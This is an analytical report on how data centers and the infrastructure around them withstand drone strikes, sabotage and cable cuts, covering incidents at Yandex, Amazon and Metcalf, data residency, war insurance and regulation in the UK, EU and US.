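European governments are considering going further, and some have begun giving infrastructure companies powers that used to belong to the military, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). Some power companies have asked for permission to shoot down drones themselves. Reuters interviewed more than 30 executives, officials and drone experts, and found that the technology was developing faster than the rules for using it. It is sometimes unclear who has the right to order a response.

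The companies have a strong argument, because their staff are already on site when a drone appears. But a falling drone can hurt someone, and a nervous guard might shoot at a journalist's camera drone or a medical delivery. Training and a limited list of equipment, as in the American rule, would reduce these risks whether the operator worked for the police or a power company.

In late August 2026, Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones, Antoniuk reported. The decree covers telecommunications, energy, transport and utilities, and Russian media said it also affects data centers, especially those used by government agencies and banks.

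The threat of a takeover gives companies a reason to stop putting off the expense, but not the means to defend themselves. According to Lukatsky, Russia until recently barred private companies from buying counter-drone technology, and they still lack people who know how to use it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, admitted in October that protecting data centers was very difficult and fairly expensive, Vesti reported. The ministry's October recommendations include a center through which operators can coordinate with the military and emergency services, which may help more than the decree.

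### What lies outside the fence?

Data center owners can't post guards along every power line and cable that serves their sites. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* therefore tells customers to ask whether a site has physically separate communications routes, more than one power supply, and backup power. Attacks and accidents since 2013 support this advice.

#### The Metcalf substation, 2013

In the early hours of April 16, 2013, someone cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then fired more than 100 rifle shots into it. The shooting disabled 17 large transformers at the substation, which helps supply Silicon Valley. Repairs took almost a month and cost more than $15 million. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity and asking local power plants to produce more. Investigators have never publicly identified the attackers.

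The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, announced a $100 million program to improve security at its most important substations. The company was still working on Metcalf in August 2014 when burglars got in and stole construction equipment. Federal regulators also approved a national standard that year requiring companies to identify the substations whose loss could destabilize the wider grid, assess the threats to them, prepare a security plan and have an outside organization review it.

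This standard covers a small share of substations. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some for four days. The standard did not cover those substations because they served local customers and were not important enough to the wider grid. The national rules are meant to protect the grid rather than any one customer, so a data center that depends on a similar substation would need its own generators or a second supply.

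#### Arson in Berlin, 2025 and 2026

On September 9, 2025, arsonists set fire to two electricity pylons in southeastern Berlin. About 50,000 homes and businesses lost power, and the last got it back after about 60 hours. The outage also affected the Adlershof technology park. An anonymous statement claimed responsibility and described companies there as the target.

Another fire, on January 3, 2026, damaged high-voltage cables on a bridge in the southwest of the city. It cut off power to about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses in freezing weather, and full service didn't return until January 7. Some people, mostly ordinary residents, had no heating for four days. A letter in the name of the far-left Volcano Group claimed responsibility for the attack and condemned fossil fuels and AI's energy use.

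Such a long outage also affects communications. A street cabinet with only the four hours of backup power that Ofcom expects in Britain would have lost power on the first day. A data center with plenty of fuel could have kept running while people nearby were unable to connect to it.

After the second fire, Berlin officials promised more video surveillance of exposed sites, and federal ministers wanted to publish less detail about where infrastructure is. At the end of January, the German parliament passed a law, under discussion since before the fire, that requires operators of critical infrastructure to assess their risks, protect their sites and report incidents. Most of Berlin's power lines are underground, which makes the few exposed stretches easier to watch. But cameras only help if someone can respond quickly, and a fire may do its damage before anyone arrives.

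#### The Red Sea cables, 2025

On September 6, 2025, several submarine cables broke in the Red Sea near Jeddah, slowing internet connections in countries including India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud that traffic through the Middle East might be delayed, then rerouted it. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, thought a commercial ship had probably dragged its anchor across the cables. If so, the cuts were accidental, like most of the 150 to 200 cable faults worldwide each year.

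The effect on AI services would have been small because a detour adds only a fraction of a second to a request. Losing many cables at once would be worse because the remaining routes could run out of capacity.

Burying cables near the shore protects them from many anchors, but nobody can fence off thousands of kilometers of seabed. NATO began extra patrols in the Baltic Sea in January 2025, after several cables there broke. Patrols may deter a captain who is damaging cables on purpose, and they make it easier to identify the ship afterward. Telecom companies have mostly looked for ways around the Red Sea, including new routes over land. Russia seems to have reached a similar conclusion about its own networks. According to EconoTimes, a deputy digital minister, Dmitry Ugnivenko, said in October 2026 that a task force had chosen communications sites to protect, and he emphasized backup capacity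 for the main lines and the points where they meet.

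## What have operators and governments changed to limit the loss of a site?

Some attacks get past every defense, so operators also have to plan for losing a whole site. Since the strikes of 2026, Yandex has changed its backup settings, and the UAE has been reconsidering the design of its largest AI project. Insurers have cut their cover in the Gulf so much that the owner of a large AI data center there would bear nearly all the risk of war. Governments have moved more slowly, and some of their rules make it harder to keep a copy of data somewhere safe.

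### Backups by default

Yandex says it lost data only where customers had no backup on its platform. It now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can opt out, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). The announced change applies only to new machines, so older ones may still have no backup.

This setting could have prevented much of Yandex's permanent data loss, since many people never change default settings. It couldn't have kept taxis or payments running, and it offers less protection against hackers who can also erase backups, as the hackers who attacked Beget did.

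Amazon's customers in Bahrain also needed a copy of their data in another region, which is cheap to store. Amazon's list price for ordinary storage in its main US regions has long been about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, and sending data between those regions costs about two cents per gigabyte. A company with 10 terabytes would pay roughly $200 to send the first copy and $230 a month to keep it. Some prices in the Gulf are higher, but storage is still a small part of the bill.

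Most of the cost is for servers. Suppose the same company spends $20,000 a month on them and wants to be able to resume work in a second region. The costs below follow from those assumptions, and the recovery times are rough guesses.

| What the company keeps in the second region | Extra cost per month | Time to resume work |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the data | About $230 | Days, if it can find servers to rent |
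| A copy and a tenth of the usual servers | About $2,200 | Hours |
| A complete duplicate | About $20,000 | Minutes |

Few small companies would choose the option in the last row. The option in the first row costs only about 1% of the server bill, so price alone doesn't explain why so many customers skipped it. Some had to keep their data in the country. Others probably thought they were already safe, because cloud companies had long recommended using several zones in one region as the normal protection against disasters. A second region also takes engineers time to set up and test, and before March 2026 no air strike was known to have disabled a cloud region.

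Customers who rely on the measure in the first row may also all look for servers at the same time. After the third strike, Yandex referred its customers to its competitors Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. According to Meduza's list, most of these companies' Russian sites were in Moscow or St. Petersburg. A week later, a drone hit a St. Petersburg data center serving VKontakte, which belongs to the same group as VK Cloud. There is no public evidence that VK Cloud's customers lost anything. Still, a second supplier offers limited protection if the same drones can reach both suppliers' sites.

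#### Can a cloud company hide its sites?

Yandex has also opened availability zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. ServerNews adds that they are in the Russian regions and that their number is still growing.

Spreading the cloud over more sites should reduce the damage from any one strike. The benefit of keeping sites secret is harder to judge. A small data center in an ordinary building may stay hidden for a while, but a large one needs heavy power connections and hundreds of workers, which are hard to conceal. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces published a map that they said showed the site of Stargate UAE, the first phase of the big AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The location wasn't public at the time, and two people familiar with the project later confirmed it to Reuters.

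Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to judge their own risk. The company that ran out of spare capacity in October doesn't disclose where its zones are, so a bank that rents servers in two of them can't check how far apart they are or whether they share a substation.

### Should a country keep its data abroad?

About a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the rules to allow government data to move to commercial clouds, and officials began copying registers to servers in other European countries. Some of the data left the country on portable storage devices that Amazon supplied. Microsoft later reported that an early Russian missile strike had hit a government data center. ABC News credits the foreign servers with helping to limit the damage from Russian attacks since then.

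Russia took the opposite approach. According to the same Associated Press story, its policy requires all data to stay in the country, which Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, said makes Russia's infrastructure "relatively easier to take down". The main law, in force since 2015, is somewhat narrower. It covers Russian citizens' personal data and has generally allowed a second copy abroad under certain conditions, but a company that wants to avoid trouble with the authorities has good reason not to keep one.

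Yandex could have used a site abroad, since it set up servers in Kazakhstan in 2024 and VK Cloud has two availability zones there. Ukraine would have had strong reasons not to bomb a neutral country, so copies in Kazakhstan would probably have survived. Yet Kazakh customers couldn't order taxis after the October strikes, so a site abroad evidently isn't enough if the service still depends on a database near Moscow.

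#### What does a country give up?

A government that stores its data abroad depends on another government and usually on a foreign company. Under a 2018 US law, courts can order an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in another country. A company can also cut off service, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

Encryption solves only part of this problem. If a ministry encrypts a backup and keeps the key at home, the host can't read it but can still refuse to return it. A system that runs abroad is more exposed, because its servers normally must decrypt the data to use it.

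These concerns explain why a copy abroad suits Ukraine much better than Russia. Ukraine had friendly neighbors with good data centers. A Russian ministry that had stored its records in Germany would probably have lost access to them in 2022. Russia's policy also keeps data within easy reach of its security services, which gives the government a reason to support the policy and many citizens a reason to dislike it.

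Under a 2017 agreement that predates these attacks, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" with legal protection similar to that of a diplomatic mission. Luxembourg's officials can't enter or search it without Estonia's permission. The arrangement works because the two countries trust each other. It covers state registers rather than every bank and clinic.

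#### Permission that comes too late

Private companies faced the same choice in the Gulf. An insurance platform in the UAE wanted to move its work out of Amazon's damaged region in March, but it needed a regulator's approval because local rules required insurance data to stay in the country. Jabbour proposes "emergency data mobility" for such cases, under which a government would relax these rules during a defined crisis.

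The proposal would have helped only companies whose data was still readable, because data held only on wrecked servers in Bahrain could no longer be moved. Regulators could prevent more losses by approving encrypted copies abroad in advance and limiting when companies may use them. Ukraine's timing also shows why acting early matters, since a week later its officials would have been copying files under bombardment.

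For an AI service, the rules mainly affect customers' records and conversations. The finished model usually isn't personal data, so a developer can often keep a copy in another country even if its users' files have to stay.

### Where should the next campus go?

The largest change of plan since the strikes is to the UAE's AI campus. Emirati officials announced it in May 2025, during a visit by Donald Trump, as a single ten-square-mile site with five gigawatts of power. In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the design because of the war. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

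Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked. The first phase is going ahead at its original site. The cluster's first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. Two people said that the builders would modify the first phase to protect it from air attack, and that the later phases would move elsewhere.

The officials are considering several kinds of protection:

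- underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's
- interceptors and jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete
- extra backup power and cooling

None of this is final, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the UAE was to a new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned but the details were under "continuous review". Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, notes that Dubai may also put parts of its new airport below ground, so the concern isn't limited to AI.

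#### Is OpenAI still coming?

OpenAI had agreed to be the campus's first tenant and eventually to take 20% of its capacity, or one gigawatt, as much as the whole first phase. In mid-September, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that the deal appeared to have stalled, because OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease.

Some later reports were more definite than the original. *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, states in its headline that OpenAI had suspended its plans. That could explain why the lease was unsigned, but so could a long negotiation over who would pay for air defenses. OpenAI didn't answer the Journal's questions, but it had told Reuters a few days earlier that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.

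OpenAI still does business in the UAE. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). But the lease would be better evidence of how OpenAI judges the danger, because a company can sell AI services to Abu Dhabi and accept its money while running the models somewhere safer.

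#### Many small sites or a few large ones?

Developers build huge campuses because one site needs only one set of permits, one main power connection and one specialist staff. Training also works best when the chips are close together. Jabbour cites a survey of US markets in which data centers cost $9.3 million to $15 million per megawatt, excluding chips. A badly chosen small site could therefore cost more per megawatt than a well-chosen large one.

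Dispersal reduces the damage from a strike only to the extent that buildings on a large campus depend on each other. If each hit disables one 200-megawatt building, five hits disable a gigawatt of capacity, whether the buildings stand together or far apart. But if the buildings share a power supply or a cooling plant, one hit on that equipment could stop them all. The UAE could therefore get some of the benefit of dispersal by giving each part of a single campus its own power and cooling.

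Dispersal also makes air defense harder. A battery of interceptors can protect one campus, so ten sites spread across a country would need ten batteries. A new Patriot battery costs around a billion dollars, including its missiles. The UAE is considering both dispersal and air defense, but it may not be able to afford much air defense if it commits fully to dispersal.

A more basic problem is that one attack affected separate Amazon zones in the UAE. Spacing them farther apart might not have helped, because Iran's drones could reach the whole country. Spreading sites across the UAE protects more against a lucky hit than against a determined campaign.

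It makes more sense to divide the work by type. Inference suits many modest sites near users, while a large training cluster is harder to split and is safest where an enemy's drones can't easily reach it. By that reasoning, the Gulf is a better place for inference than for training, though its governments want to do both.

### Who pays when a site is gone?

On October 11, the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to count attacks with "drones, missiles, and other weapons" as force majeure, the legal term for an event outside a company's control that excuses it from its obligations. The clause shifted the cost of future attacks from Yandex to its customers but did not prevent any losses.

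The clause may not settle every dispute. Russian law generally excuses a business only for events that were extraordinary and impossible to prevent in the circumstances. A customer could argue that a third strike in four days was no longer extraordinary, or that Yandex could have prevented the data loss by keeping copies elsewhere. It is also doubtful that a change made on October 11 could apply to the strikes of October 8 and 9.

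Yandex waived all its cloud fees until the end of October, and Amazon had taken a similar step in the Gulf. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* put the cost of Amazon's credits to customers at a reported $150 million and said insurance wouldn't cover it. Amazon takes in that much revenue in about two hours. A waived bill is poor compensation for customers if their lost files were worth far more than the monthly fee.

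#### What war insurance covers

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so it wouldn't have paid for most of the damage in 2026. *Conflict and geopolitical instability* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that owners who want war coverage have to buy it separately. *Physical damage and business interruption*, by the insurance broker Lockton, describes several kinds of policy, with gaps in coverage between them.

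| Policy | Covers | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary property | Fires, floods and other accidents | Usually excludes war and terrorism |
| Sabotage and terrorism | Attacks with a political, ideological or religious motive | The motive or the attacker may be uncertain |
| War risk | Wars, insurrections and major conflicts | May not cover less conventional attacks |
| Political violence | A broad range, from riots to war | Lost income without physical damage may need an extra clause |
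| Contingent business interruption | Income lost because a supplier's or customer's site is damaged | Claims are often hard to assess |

The last row matters most to a bank in Dubai whose app stopped because Amazon's building was on fire. The bank's own property was undamaged, so it would have needed a policy that covered damage to a supplier and didn't exclude war.

Insurance payouts can depend on whether an attack is classed as terrorism or war. Global Reinsurance reported uncertainty over which label Gulf governments would give Iran's missile and drone attacks, with large consequences for claims. Iran's armed forces openly claimed many of the attacks, which would seem to make them acts of war. A company that bought only terrorism cover might then not be paid.

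#### The price of cover in the Gulf

Before the war, $100 million of war and terrorism cover in the Middle East cost about $250,000 a year. By early April 2026 it cost $5 million, according to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). If we ignore insurers' own costs and profit, the old price implies that they expected a total loss once in 400 years, and the new price once in 20 years.

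The limit on cover matters even more than the price. Peiser said a developer could once buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single data center, but the maximum had fallen to about $100 million. Stargate UAE is supposed to cost $30 billion, so a $100 million policy would cover about a third of 1% of that. If the campus were destroyed, its owners and the UAE government would bear almost all of the loss.

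These figures are from the first weeks of the war, and the market may have changed since. Lockton estimates the region's losses from property damage and interrupted business at about $2.1 billion since February, with more claims likely. Insurers are therefore unlikely to return to the old terms soon.

Insurance might have paid for new servers in 2026, which matters most to a small hosting company that couldn't otherwise afford them, but it wouldn't have kept any service running or recovered any files. High premiums may also discourage investors from putting too much in one dangerous place, but they lose that effect if a government covers the risk to attract investment.

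### What does the law require?

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy and water. The government promised operators more help preparing for and recovering from serious incidents, including better access to security agencies. The designation itself imposed no new duties and did not provide backup sites. It might speed up the response to an attack like the one in Nashville, where police kept repair crews away for hours.

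The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would cover data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their service, report a serious incident within 24 hours, give a fuller account within 72 hours, and tell affected customers. The largest fines would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

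Faster notice would have been useful in 2026, when Yandex and Amazon were both slow to mention drones. Customers who knew that a building had been bombed might have started moving their remaining data sooner, although they could not have used the notice to recover what was already lost.

#### Europe's two directives

The European Union adopted two directives in 2022, one mainly about network security (NIS2) and the other about the physical resilience of critical entities (CER). CER exempts digital infrastructure, including data centers, from most of its duties because NIS2 already requires cloud and data center companies to protect their systems against all hazards, including physical ones. National governments can add stricter rules.

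Under NIS2, these companies have to plan for backups, disaster recovery and problems with suppliers. Detailed rules from 2024 require them to store backup copies far enough from the main site to escape a disaster there. Of the regulations discussed here, this requirement comes closest to preventing the data losses of 2026.

The rule still has two weaknesses. A provider can follow it for its own systems while leaving customers to decide whether to back up their virtual machines, as Yandex did. The rule is also designed for a disaster at one site. A backup 50 kilometers away would survive almost any fire or flood but might not survive a war, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain found. A regulator could test for this second weakness by asking each company what it would lose if all its sites in a region went out of service at once.

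#### The United States

American policy treats data centers as part of the communications and information technology sectors, not as a critical sector of their own. CISA advises operators, and a 2022 law requires it to write rules making critical infrastructure companies report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, must make backup plans under the rules for their industries. But no general federal rule requires a data center company to keep a second site or enough spare capacity to replace a lost one.

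The US government has put more effort into getting data centers built. In July 2025, for example, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for large ones. The new capacity could improve resilience if it is spread across different places and some of it is kept spare, but the order requires neither. An American company that depends on an AI service therefore has to check its contract or ask the provider whether the service could survive the loss of one campus.
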